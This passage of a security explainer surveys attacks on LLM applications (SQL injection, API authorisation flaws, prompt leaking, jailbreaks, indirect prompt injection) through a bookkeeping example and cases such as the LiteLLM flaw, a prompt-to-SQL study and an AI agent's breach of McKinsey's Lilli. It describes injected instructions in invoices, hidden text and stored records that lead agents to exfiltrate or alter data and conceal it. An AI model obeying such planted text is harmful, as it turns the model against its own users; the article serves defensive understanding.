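# Types of attack on LLM applications: SQL injection, API flaws, prompt leaking, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

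## How an LLM application works and where it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and predicts how it continues. An LLM application is the software that sends text to the model and uses its reply, usually with a database, an interface for other programs (API) and some tools attached. Examples include customer-service assistants, search engines that answer in full sentences and coding assistants. Attackers have found ways into most parts of these applications, and security writing often groups five types of attack together: SQL injection, API vulnerabilities, prompt leaking, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. The first two are older than LLMs and also affect software that doesn't use one, while the other three depend on the language model.

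### One request, from question to reply

Take an imaginary bookkeeping service. A few hundred small firms subscribe to it. Their suppliers send invoices straight to the service, and staff at each firm can ask an assistant about the invoices their firm has received. An employee of a bakery opens invoice 4471 on the service's web page and types a question: why is this so much higher than last month's? Between the question and the answer, roughly this happens:

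1. The web page sends the question to the service's API (application programming interface), the set of addresses and message formats through which programs call the application. The message also carries the invoice number and proof that the employee has signed in.
2. An access check on the server works out who is calling and whether that person may see invoice 4471.
3. The application's code writes a query in SQL, the language of most business databases, and the database returns the invoice's date, amount and supplier.
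4. The code fetches the invoice itself, a PDF that the supplier wrote, and extracts the text.
5. The code assembles a prompt. First comes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions ("answer only questions about invoices", say), then the employee's question, the database record and the text of the PDF.
6. The model processes the prompt and produces a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that asks for last month's invoice from the same supplier. The application's code carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.
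7. This time the model produces an answer (flour went up, and there is a new delivery charge), and the API returns it to the web page.

Some products let the model write the database query, and some search thousands of documents before including a few in the prompt, but tool calls work in much the same way in all of them. The model itself cannot open a database or send a message. It produces a request, and ordinary code carries out the request with whatever permissions the developer gave that code. This matters for security because, if the assistant has a tool for sending email, text the model produces can cause an email to be sent. An application that can act through tools in this way is called an agent.

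### What the model receives

A programmer sees the prompt as a list of messages, each labelled with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that the library converts this list into the single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model receives. Control tokens mark where each message begins or ends.

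Models learn these markers as conventions during training. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the prompt omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, so they influence what the model writes next but don't isolate one part of the text from another.

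For the bakery's question, the sequence on the model's second run looks something like this:

| Part of the sequence | Who wrote it | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The service's developer | System |
| The question | The bakery's employee | User |
| Database record of invoice 4471 | The service's code, from the supplier's figures | Tool (in some designs, user) |
| Text of the PDF | The supplier | Tool (in some designs, user) |
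| Request for last month's invoice | The model | Assistant |
| Last month's invoice | The supplier | Tool |

The labels are meant to set how much authority each piece of text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Whether a model follows this ranking depends on its training, and the evidence is discouraging. The paper cites earlier experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often did not change the output.

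Passing instructions and input to a model as separate parameters does not prevent prompt injection either. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an OpenAI model that took "instruction" and "input" separately and still followed instructions placed in the input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. A database does distinguish them, which is the main reason prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection.

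### Where the five attacks enter

In SQL injection, a database executes input as part of a command because the application pasted that input into the query. In the bookkeeping service, this happens between the API and the database. If the code builds its query by pasting the invoice number from the request into an SQL statement, a caller can replace the number with characters that end the value and start a new command. Willison gives the textbook example of a "username" that deletes the whole table of users. The standard protection is a parameterised query, in which the code fixes the query's structure first and supplies the values separately, so that a value cannot become a command.

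An API vulnerability is a flaw in the interface through which programs call an application, such as a missing check of who is calling or what they may see. The flaw in this example is in the access check. The bakery's employee changes the invoice number in the request from 4471 to 4472, which belongs to a garage in another town. If the server checks only that the caller has signed in, and not whether the caller's firm owns the invoice, it returns the garage's invoice. The request contains no malicious text, and the model plays no part. Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing tools, points out that an LLM application is usually both an API server and an API client, because it answers calls from browsers and makes its own calls to the model's provider or a mail service. Permissions and usage limits need attention in both directions.

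Prompt leaking, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection are semantic attacks. They exploit how a model interprets text, rather than the grammar of a query language or a missing check.

Prompt leaking means getting an application to reveal its system prompt. The attacker would normally type a request into the bookkeeping assistant's question box, and the reply would include the developer's instructions. An early public example involved a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used the model GPT-3 to answer any post that mentioned remote work. Willison records that when a user asked the bot for its initial instructions, it replied that its instructions were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

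A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something forbidden by its own safety rules, which are set by the company that trained it, not by the bookkeeping service. An employee who uses the same question box to coax the assistant into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it. This attack doesn't use the invoices or the database, and the same words might well work on the model outside the application.

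Prompt injection is untrusted text that makes a model depart from the instructions of the application or its user. In direct injection, the usual means of prompt leaking, the person using the application types the text. In indirect injection, a third party places it in content that the model later reads. In the example, the third party is a supplier who never signs in to the assistant. The supplier's invoice includes a sentence addressed to the model, perhaps telling it to describe the bill as already approved. The sentence has no effect until the bakery's employee asks about the invoice and the service fetches the PDF, which puts the supplier's sentence in the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

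If the assistant can also send email, the sentence might be an instruction to email the bakery's other invoices to an outside address. The supplier has no right to those invoices, but the assistant can access them. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that ends up using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) lists several routes other than an invoice, including web pages that a search tool retrieves, emails that an assistant processes automatically and code that a programming assistant imports. It also describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot along with an instruction that the attacker slipped in. The user delivers the attack, but it is better to count it as indirect because a third party wrote the instruction.

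In hidden-instruction injection, a subtype of indirect prompt injection, the instruction reaches the model but does not show on the viewer's screen. Greshake and colleagues found that invisible text on a web page could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the browser. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening model to approve it for interview. In the bookkeeping service, the instruction could be white lettering in the margin of the PDF.

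### What "network-style" means

All five types of attack are network-style, meaning that an attacker can attempt them remotely through interfaces the application keeps open for ordinary business, such as the web page, the API and the address that receives invoices.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) allows a more exact statement. CVSS is a standard way to record the main characteristics of a software flaw and turn them into a severity score. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, supports its version 4.0, which came out in November 2023. One of the characteristics is the attack vector, which describes how near the attacker has to get. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, a reference page from a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out four values:

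- Physical: the attacker has to touch the machine.
- Local: the attacker works at the machine's own keyboard or through a remote terminal session, or relies on a legitimate user to do something, such as open a malicious document.
- Adjacent: the attacker has to be close by in some sense, for instance within Bluetooth range, on the same local network or inside a company's virtual private network (VPN).
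- Network: the attacker can be further off than that, up to anywhere on the internet.

The more remote the attacker can be, the higher the score, on the assumption that more people could then make the attempt.

Under these CVSS definitions, SQL injection through the invoice number of a public web service gets the value Network. If the same service were behind a company VPN, the value would probably drop to Adjacent, even though the faulty line of code would be the same. Injections carried in documents are harder to classify. A PDF that a supplier emails in and the service reads on its own server looks like Network. A PDF that an employee has to open in a program on a laptop looks more like Local, because the definition of Local includes tricking a user into opening a malicious document.

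The word can also cause confusion with attacks on network protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. In packet injection, for example, an attacker forges packets of data that seem to belong to someone else's connection. The five attacks on LLM applications instead use well-formed messages that travel by the normal route. CVSS does not separate the two kinds of attack, however. The version 3 specification, in a passage that the security company Tripwire quotes, illustrated a network attack with a specially crafted packet sent across the internet to knock a system out of service. A sentence typed into a chat box can receive the same value, because the label describes how the attacker gets in, not what goes wrong afterwards.

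### Where the names come from

Descriptions of SQL injection began to circulate in the late 1990s, including a 1998 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. Willison is usually credited with coining the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a sentence into French, instead followed an instruction in the sentence, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such an instruction. Willison named the attack after SQL injection because developers built such services by joining their own text and a stranger's into one string, as in applications vulnerable to SQL injection.

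The term is a few months older. Willison (2025) credits it to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack". Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Greshake and colleagues added "indirect" in 2023, observing that people had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

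The term "jailbreak" spread soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and writers have never agreed on how it relates to prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. An earlier edition of *LLM01*, an entry in a well-known list of risks from the security nonprofit OWASP, treated "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* is by a writer who once regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection but later abandoned that view. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a more privileged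 role.

Because of these differences, two papers may each report an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the stated goal) for "prompt injection" but measure different things. The attacks in the cases that follow are named by the rule they break, so one message can be two types of attack. An employee's message to the bookkeeping assistant is direct prompt injection if it makes the assistant ignore the developer's instruction to discuss only invoices, and a jailbreak if it makes the model produce something its maker's safety rules forbid.

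### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each documented case, whatever name its discoverers gave it:

- Which component misreads the input? It may be the database, the access check or the model, and a fix in the wrong one achieves little.
- Who is the attacker? A stranger on the internet, a customer with a valid account and a supplier who never opens the application need very different kinds of access. In indirect prompt injection the user is often the victim.
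- Which rule does the attack break? The rule may protect somebody's records, or it may be an instruction from the application's developer or a safety policy of the model's maker.
- What repairs it? A rewritten query can remove a flaw for good. Further training of the model, or tighter limits on its tools, may only make the attack succeed less often or do less damage when it does.

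## SQL injection: the LiteLLM gateway and queries written by a model

The weakness behind SQL injection often shows up by accident before anybody attacks it. Suppose the bookkeeping service has a page where staff look up a supplier's contact person by surname. The code takes whatever the employee typed and pastes it between two quotation marks. For Baker, the database receives this:

`SELECT phone FROM contacts WHERE surname = 'Baker'`

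For O'Brien, it receives this:

`SELECT phone FROM contacts WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

In SQL, a single quotation mark opens a piece of text and the next one closes it. The database therefore treats the "O" in "O'Brien" as the whole surname and "Brien" as the next part of the command. That isn't valid SQL, so the page shows an error. The person searching has accidentally changed which part of the line counts as a command. An attacker does this on purpose and puts valid SQL after the quotation mark.

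*SQL Injection Attacks* (2025), a university textbook chapter, goes through the possible repairs. The service could refuse names that contain punctuation, but then nobody could look up O'Brien. It could "escape" the input, which means marking each quotation mark so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. The rules for this are intricate and vary between databases, and OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* strongly discourages relying on it. Both sources recommend the parameterised query, also called a prepared statement:

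`SELECT phone FROM contacts WHERE surname = ?`

The question mark holds a place for the surname, which the database only compares with the surnames on file. O'Brien now works like any other name, and an attacker's command is treated as a surname that matches nobody. But a placeholder can stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column, so where a user's choice affects those names, OWASP advises checking it against a list of permitted ones.

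### A flaw in LiteLLM's key check

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to language models. An organisation that uses models from several companies can send all its requests through one LiteLLM server, which stores the organisation's key for each provider. A key is a secret string that identifies the paying customer. Staff and programs receive "virtual keys" that work only at the gateway. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study from the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM supports more than 100 providers and is present in about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

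Each request to the gateway carries a virtual key in its Authorization header, and the gateway looks up the key in its database to check whether the caller is allowed in. CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in this lookup. According to OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, the code mixed the caller's key into the text of the query, which is the same mistake as in the O'Brien example. An attacker without a valid key could send a specially written header to any address that accepts model requests and reach the faulty query through the gateway's error-handling code. The attacker could then read the gateway's database and perhaps change it.

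The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Version 1.83.7 fixes it by passing the key to the database as a separate parameter. The advisory credits Tencent YunDing Security Lab with the discovery. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, write in *Security Update* that the report came through the company's bug bounty programme. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* lists GitHub's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, and the advisory also gives 9.8 under the older CVSS 3.1. Both scores count as critical. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by a user.

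The disclosure and the first known attack fell within about a week:

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | LiteLLM releases version 1.83.7 with the repair |
| 20 April, 21:14 | The advisory appears on LiteLLM's own page on GitHub |
| 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub indexes the advisory in its global database |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attempt to exploit the flaw |
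| 8 May | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists the flaw as exploited |
| 11 May | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies to deal with it |

The release date comes from Paganini (2026), *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, and the times come from Clark (2026), *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the security company Sysdig. Clark puts the first attempt 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub indexed the advisory. The Hacker News (2026) misstates the interval as roughly 26 hours and seven minutes. It also puts the attempt at 16:17 on 26 April, apparently confusing it with the time GitHub indexed the advisory two days earlier.

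Clark counts from the indexing because automated alerts draw on the global database, so that is when many defenders could first have heard of the flaw. Attackers had longer, because the advisory appeared on LiteLLM's own page more than five days before the first recorded attempt, and the repaired code had been public for a day before the advisory. The 36 hours therefore fairly measure how little warning defenders had, but they don't show how fast the attacker worked.

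The requests went straight to three tables in the gateway's database. One holds the virtual keys, another the credentials for model providers, and the third the gateway's configuration, which usually includes the master key and the database's connection details. Sysdig saw no requests for the tables of users or teams. When a table name in lower case returned nothing, the next request used LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation, and Clark infers that the attacker had read the published database layout or had help from an LLM. About twenty minutes after the first series, a second IP address in the same network sent a similar set within 25 seconds. The last request in that set was a crude catch-all, which looks to Clark like an automated tool reaching the end of its list.

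Sysdig's sensors recorded what somebody tried and when, but Clark found no sign that the attempt succeeded. Sysdig saw nobody use stolen keys or create new ones. Clark describes the finding as notable for speed and precision, "not a confirmed compromise". The sensors cannot show what happened on other LiteLLM servers, how many organisations had keys stolen, or whether a more careful attacker had arrived earlier. CISA lists the flaw as exploited but names no victims.

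This uncertainty affects the advice to operators. Dholakia and Jaffer recommend upgrading and then searching the database's query history for signs of an attack, if untrusted networks could reach the server. Clark would treat every internet-facing server that ran an affected version as compromised and replace all its keys. Clark's advice takes more work but is easier to defend, because upgrading fixes the query but doesn't cancel a key that someone has already copied, and LiteLLM by default accepts a virtual key from any internet address.

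The malicious text was in a header, and the body of each request, where a prompt would normally go, was either empty or 75 bytes long. No language model was deceived. The faulty query ran before the gateway had decided whether to admit the caller, and the same mistake in a shop's login page would have been just as exploitable. Language models matter here because the database held keys to their providers' services. Clark notes that a single row of stored credentials often includes an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's cloud.

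The fix also covered only one query. SQL injection was among the flaws in Lilli, the AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. Attackers could also get into some LiteLLM servers without SQL injection. Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM servers for its September 2026 study and found that 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no key.

### When the model writes the query

LiteLLM's developers wrote the faulty query themselves. Other applications use a language model to write queries, so that users can ask questions the developers didn't foresee. The bakery's owner might ask which suppliers have raised their prices twice since spring. The model turns the question into SQL, and the application runs it.

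Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, examined how an attacker could abuse this arrangement. The work first appeared as a preprint, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), and then under its new title at ICSE 2025, a software engineering conference. The researchers considered five frameworks, which are packages of ready-made code for connecting models to other software, and chose the two most popular, LangChain and LlamaIndex. In LangChain's simpler design, called a chain, a question goes through three steps:

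1. LangChain inserts the question into a prompt template, along with a description of the database's tables, and asks the model for an SQL query.
2. LangChain runs the query on the database.
3. LangChain adds the results to the prompt and asks the model for an answer in ordinary language.

The other design, the agent, can run several queries for one question.

The researchers built a small job marketplace with a chatbot. Its database had a table of users, with their email addresses and phone numbers, and a table of job adverts. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything. The attacker was assumed to have only a web browser and no knowledge of the source code or database layout, and so had to get the layout from the chatbot first. The researchers ran each attack 20 times with GPT-3.5 on its least random setting.

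The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, and the defence that the researchers later found to work:

| What the attacker achieved | Where the text entered | Chain | Agent | Effective defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted tables | Chatbot, unrestricted prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Changed records | Chatbot, unrestricted prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Copied the users table | Chatbot, unrestricted prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting or preloaded data |
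| Deleted a table despite a ban on changes | Chatbot, restricted prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | Chatbot, restricted prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting or preloaded data |
| Gave other users a false answer | Stored job advert | 100% | 60% | LLM guard |
| Changed a victim's email address and hid the change | Stored text | Not applicable | 100% | Query checking or LLM guard |

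With the unrestricted prompt, a request in plain English was enough, because LangChain's default template did not forbid deleting tables or copying personal data. The developer had given every visitor the powers of a database administrator. It is hard to call this prompt injection, since the model did as it was asked and the application had no rule against it.

The researchers then added rules to the template. One rule forbade any change to the database. It stopped a direct request to ignore the instructions and delete the users table, but failed when the attacker asked the model to play an assistant that was allowed to run anything. Another rule limited each person to their own data. The attacker bypassed it by claiming to be somebody else, even though the application had put the real user's identity in the prompt. Pedro and colleagues know of no way to write a prompt that is provably safe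 against every input.

The attacker didn't need to use the chatbot for the attacks through stored text. A job advert could contain a sentence telling the model that there were no jobs, and the chatbot would repeat this to the next person who asked. This is indirect prompt injection, and it worked even though the database had run a proper query. In a more serious attack, the stored text led the agent to change a victim's email address when the victim asked an ordinary question. The agent then ran another query to answer the question, so nothing looked wrong. The attacker could then take over the account through password recovery.

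#### Other models and real applications

The researchers repeated the restricted-prompt attacks on seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. They did not test every combination, because Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run as agents and Tulu struggled even with the chain. The attacks worked on the other five models, though one only partly succeeded on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. These two changed the victim's email address but then mentioned it in the answer or got stuck repeating the change. Pedro and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions rather than to any resistance to the attack. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack and required more elaborate prompts.

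To see whether real software had the same weakness, they hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, installed on the researchers' own machines. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of attack, application and model. A small model that the researchers had trained to write malicious prompts succeeded in 11.

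One application, dataherald, used its own code to block all changes to the database. This made attacks that depended on changing data impossible, though the analysts could still make the application give false answers. This protection worked better than any prompt instruction in the study.

#### What the defences cost

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into an extension for LangChain, which they named LangShield.

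Query checking examines the model's SQL before it runs and can reject everything except commands that read data. It added an average of 0.7 milliseconds. Query rewriting alters the model's query so that it applies only to rows the current user may see. A request for every email address then returns only the user's own. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds. Both methods are ordinary code, so a persuasive prompt does not affect them.

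Preloading puts the user's own data in the prompt at the start, so a query is often unnecessary. The study doesn't report how long preloading takes, but a longer prompt costs more to process, and large amounts of data won't fit.

The LLM guard is a second model that inspects a query's results before the chatbot's model receives them. It is the only one of the four defenses that addresses false answers, an attack in which the query is harmless but the text it returns is malicious. The best version, which ran on GPT-3.5, flagged all 60 malicious texts in one test and 99.55% of 1,120 in a larger one, missing about five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. These are good figures for a filter, but a model had generated some of the texts in the larger test from the researchers' own prompts. An attacker who knew about the guard would write text meant to fool both models, and Pedro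 and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

The guard is also much slower than the other defences. It took 147.3 seconds to process the 60 texts, or 64.15 seconds when a smaller model screened each row first. The shorter time works out to about 1.07 seconds per text. The paper reports 0.43 seconds per sample, which would be correct for 150 texts, the number of harmless results in the other test. Either delay is tolerable in a chatbot.

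### Database agents in 2025 and 2026

These success rates come from 2023 models and don't show how often a current model would obey the same requests. The arrangement that made the attacks possible is still common and has grown more complicated. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an SQL agent that chooses among several databases, writes queries, writes and runs Python code to analyse the results, and repeats the process until it judges the answer good enough. An attacker who influences such an agent may affect the code as well as the query.

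Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested 14 attack techniques on six systems of this kind. Four were open-source (DeepAnalyze, DataInterpreter, LAMBDA and DB-GPT) and two were commercial services (Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery). The researchers assumed the attacker could supply data or ask questions but could not alter the model, the application's code or the database software. They report substantial weaknesses across current systems.

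Several of the problems they describe would get past a filter that looks for forbidden SQL. An agent might answer a series of individually permissible questions whose answers together reveal something confidential. A supplier could plant a file with an instruction to multiply all revenue figures by 1.5, and an agent with no rule about which source to prefer might follow it. Someone could also add a few skewed values to a column that the agent uses to join tables, so that a valid query uses enough resources to slow the database for everyone else.

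Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, place prompt-to-SQL injection in a larger family of "LLM-mediated web attacks". In their account, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a database, web page or other component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the flaw itself. Their evidence on SQL comes from the study by Pedro and colleagues, so their paper doesn't independently confirm that work. Their own experiment covers a related problem, in which an attacker makes an application's server send web requests to destinations the attacker chooses. They tested seven models in five scenarios and found that the models differed widely in how easily they complied.

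This explanation fits the job marketplace well. Fewer attacks would have succeeded if the model had refused more often, but they could do damage because the application used a database account with unlimited rights to run whatever SQL it received.

### Why parameters repaired LiteLLM but cannot repair the chatbot

LiteLLM's key check only needs to look up whether a given key is on file, so its developers could define the SQL command before any untrusted input arrived. Attackers then had no way to change the command.

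In the job marketplace, the model writes the command after the stranger's text arrives and under its influence. If the model writes a command to delete a table, the database correctly parses a complete, well-formed command from an account that is allowed to give it. A placeholder could still keep O'Brien's apostrophe from causing an error, but it doesn't affect whether the command reads a table or deletes it. Pedro and colleagues set aside the traditional tools for cleaning SQL input for much the same reason, since the model's query has no template to compare it with.

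The marketplace attacks that overcome a rule are prompt injections that affect a database. None of the marketplace attacks is SQL injection under the definition used for LiteLLM.

Restricted permissions help because the database applies them to every command, whether a person or a model wrote it. OWASP advises giving each application its own database account with only the rights it needs, and read-only rights where reading is enough. If an application needs only part of a table, the developer can limit its account to a view, which is a stored query that acts like a table but shows only selected rows or columns. In the bookkeeping service, the assistant could connect through a read-only account limited to a view of the bakery's invoices. Requests to read the garage's invoices or delete anything would then fail, however they were worded.

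Pedro and colleagues recommend such permissions but left them out of LangShield because developers have to set them in the database, not in the framework. But many applications connect all their users through one shared account, which Wang and colleagues warn may have wider rights than the person asking the question. If the bookkeeping assistant used one account for every subscriber, that account would need access to every firm's invoices, and the database could not distinguish the bakery's requests from the garage's.

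Permissions also don't filter text that the user is allowed to read, so a query from an account that can only view job adverts will still return the advert containing the false instruction. Nor do they prevent resource-heavy queries or stop someone inferring confidential information from several permitted answers. They limit the harm a misled model can do. This is less than LiteLLM's repair achieves, but it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

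Developers can avoid part of the problem by not letting the model write SQL, which Pedro and colleagues list first among their recommendations. Instead, the model picks from parameterised queries that developers have written and supplies only the values, such as an invoice number or a date. Users can then ask only questions that the developers anticipated, and the application still has to check that the requested invoice belongs to the caller's firm.

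## API vulnerabilities: McKinsey's Lilli platform

A parameterised query can be safe from SQL injection and still return an invoice to the wrong customer. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a short program that looks up invoices. A web page shows each customer only their own invoices, and the program puts the chosen invoice number into a parameterised query. But a caller can bypass the page and send any number, and the program will return that invoice without checking who owns it.

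### Authentication and authorisation

An API that handles private records needs two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, usually from a password or a token that the server issued at sign-in. Authorisation establishes what that caller may see or do. In the bookkeeping service, the server authenticates the caller as the bakery's employee, then checks whether the bakery owns the requested invoice. Strangers can use an API that lacks authentication. If the API authenticates callers but doesn't check their authorisation, any customer can read other customers' records.

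In MITRE's example, the server accepts a record's identifier and returns the record without checking that the caller is allowed to access it. This flaw is usually called broken object-level authorisation (BOLA), though many writers use an older term, insecure direct object reference (IDOR). MITRE suspects that IDOR is one part of BOLA but says the relationship needs more research.

ACSC, CISA and NSA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a July 2023 advisory from Australian and US government agencies, explains why this simple mistake is common. Each application has its own rules about who may see what, so developers can't fix the problem by adding a standard library. Parameterised queries work the same way in every application, but only the bookkeeping service's developers know that the bakery must not see the garage's invoices. Some automated scanners can't detect the flaw,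 but attackers can easily automate attacks that exploit it. The advisory cites a 2019 case that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files at a US company.

The agencies advise developers to refuse access by default and to run both checks on every request that reads, changes or deletes sensitive data. They also recommend long random identifiers instead of consecutive numbers, which an attacker can guess by counting upwards. Random identifiers are harder to guess but don't replace the checks, because anyone who learns one some other way can still use it.

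### How CodeWall's agent got in

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 for its own staff, who use it to chat with a model, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the main account of the case, reports that Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month and that over 70% of the firm has adopted it.

CodeWall sells security testing by AI agents, and its founder, Paul Price, was its only employee at the time. On 28 February 2026 its agent attacked Lilli from the open internet without a password or inside information. According to CodeWall, the attack went as follows:

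1. The agent found Lilli's API documentation on the public internet. It described more than 200 endpoints, the individual addresses at which an API accepts requests.
2. Most endpoints required callers to sign in, but 22 did not.
3. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to a database. It pasted part of each request into an SQL command.
4. The database's error messages repeated that part of the request. Over 15 attempts, the agent used the errors to work out the structure of the command, until the database began to return real data.
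5. The agent combined the SQL injection with an IDOR flaw and read individual employees' search histories.

The mistake in the third step is less obvious than the one in LiteLLM. Programs often send data to an API in a format called JSON, which pairs field names with values. A search for a supplier's contact might contain `{"surname": "Baker"}`, where "surname" is the field name and "Baker" is the value. Lilli's developers had passed the values to the database as separate parameters, but their code copied the field names straight into the command. A caller who writes the request by hand can change the field names as freely as the values, but developers can easily overlook this because their own web page normally supplies the names.

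The fix is a list of permitted names, which OWASP advises where placeholders don't work. In an independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian (2026) observes that most testing tools focus on values and could miss this flaw. CodeWall reports that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, missed it. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had also missed it for more than two years.

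CodeWall doesn't explain why the agent needed another flaw to read search histories in the fifth step if the injection had already opened the whole database. Perhaps the injection supplied employees' identifiers, which a different endpoint then accepted without checking who was asking.

Price told The Stack that the exercise took two hours and cost $20 in model usage. CodeWall also says the agent itself suggested McKinsey as a target, though Price had asked a model to pick out high-profile organisations that published rules for reporting security flaws.

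### What the agent could reach and what it took

CodeWall published large figures for the data that the flaws exposed:

| Data | CodeWall's figure | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, stored as plain text | McKinsey has not confirmed the number |
| Files | 728,000 | CodeWall's evidence is names and download addresses, not contents |
| User accounts | 57,000 | McKinsey has roughly 40,000 staff |
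| Prompt and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model | Later articles often call all 95 "system prompts" |
| Passages from McKinsey's research | 3.68 million | CodeWall lists them among finds "beyond the database" |

The passages are used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The application splits documents into short passages, searches for the ones relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. CodeWall describes the collection of passages as decades of McKinsey's proprietary research.

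The files are the clearest point of dispute. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall maintains that the file names were themselves sensitive and included direct download addresses for anyone who knew where to look. It does not say that its agent used these addresses to open a file. A list of file names can reveal a good deal about a consultancy, including its clients, but exposing it is a much smaller loss than exposing the documents.

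In a public statement quoted by The Stack, McKinsey confirmed that a researcher had reported "a vulnerability" in Lilli and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised outsider had accessed clients' data or confidential information.

This wording covers clients' information but not employees' accounts, search histories or the assistant's instructions. It also describes what investigators found, which depends on the records Lilli kept. Some retellings have changed its meaning. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states flatly that no client data was compromised. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports no evidence of access to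 client data "beyond the researcher's test", which wrongly implies that McKinsey found the researcher had accessed client data.

The two companies' accounts may both be true. An agent could confirm that a table held 46.5 million messages by counting its rows, without reading any messages. CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and their extent. But it also describes staff using Lilli to discuss client work, so an agent that read many messages would probably have seen client information.

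Kiledjian distinguishes between the data an attacker could reach, the data they accessed and the data they copied, and criticizes CodeWall's post for blurring the three. CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs, screenshots or any other proof, so nobody can work out the scale of the attack from the public record. Kiledjian also thinks there is too little evidence for the two-hour timeline. This kind of injection usually extracts data slowly, although detailed error messages could have sped it up.

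A flaw can make far more records accessible than anyone is known to have viewed, as in an earlier case. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, found an IDOR flaw in McHire, a recruitment service that McDonald's used. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites news reports that the flaw made 64 million records accessible. McDonald's said that the researchers had viewed five records.

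#### Disclosure and permission

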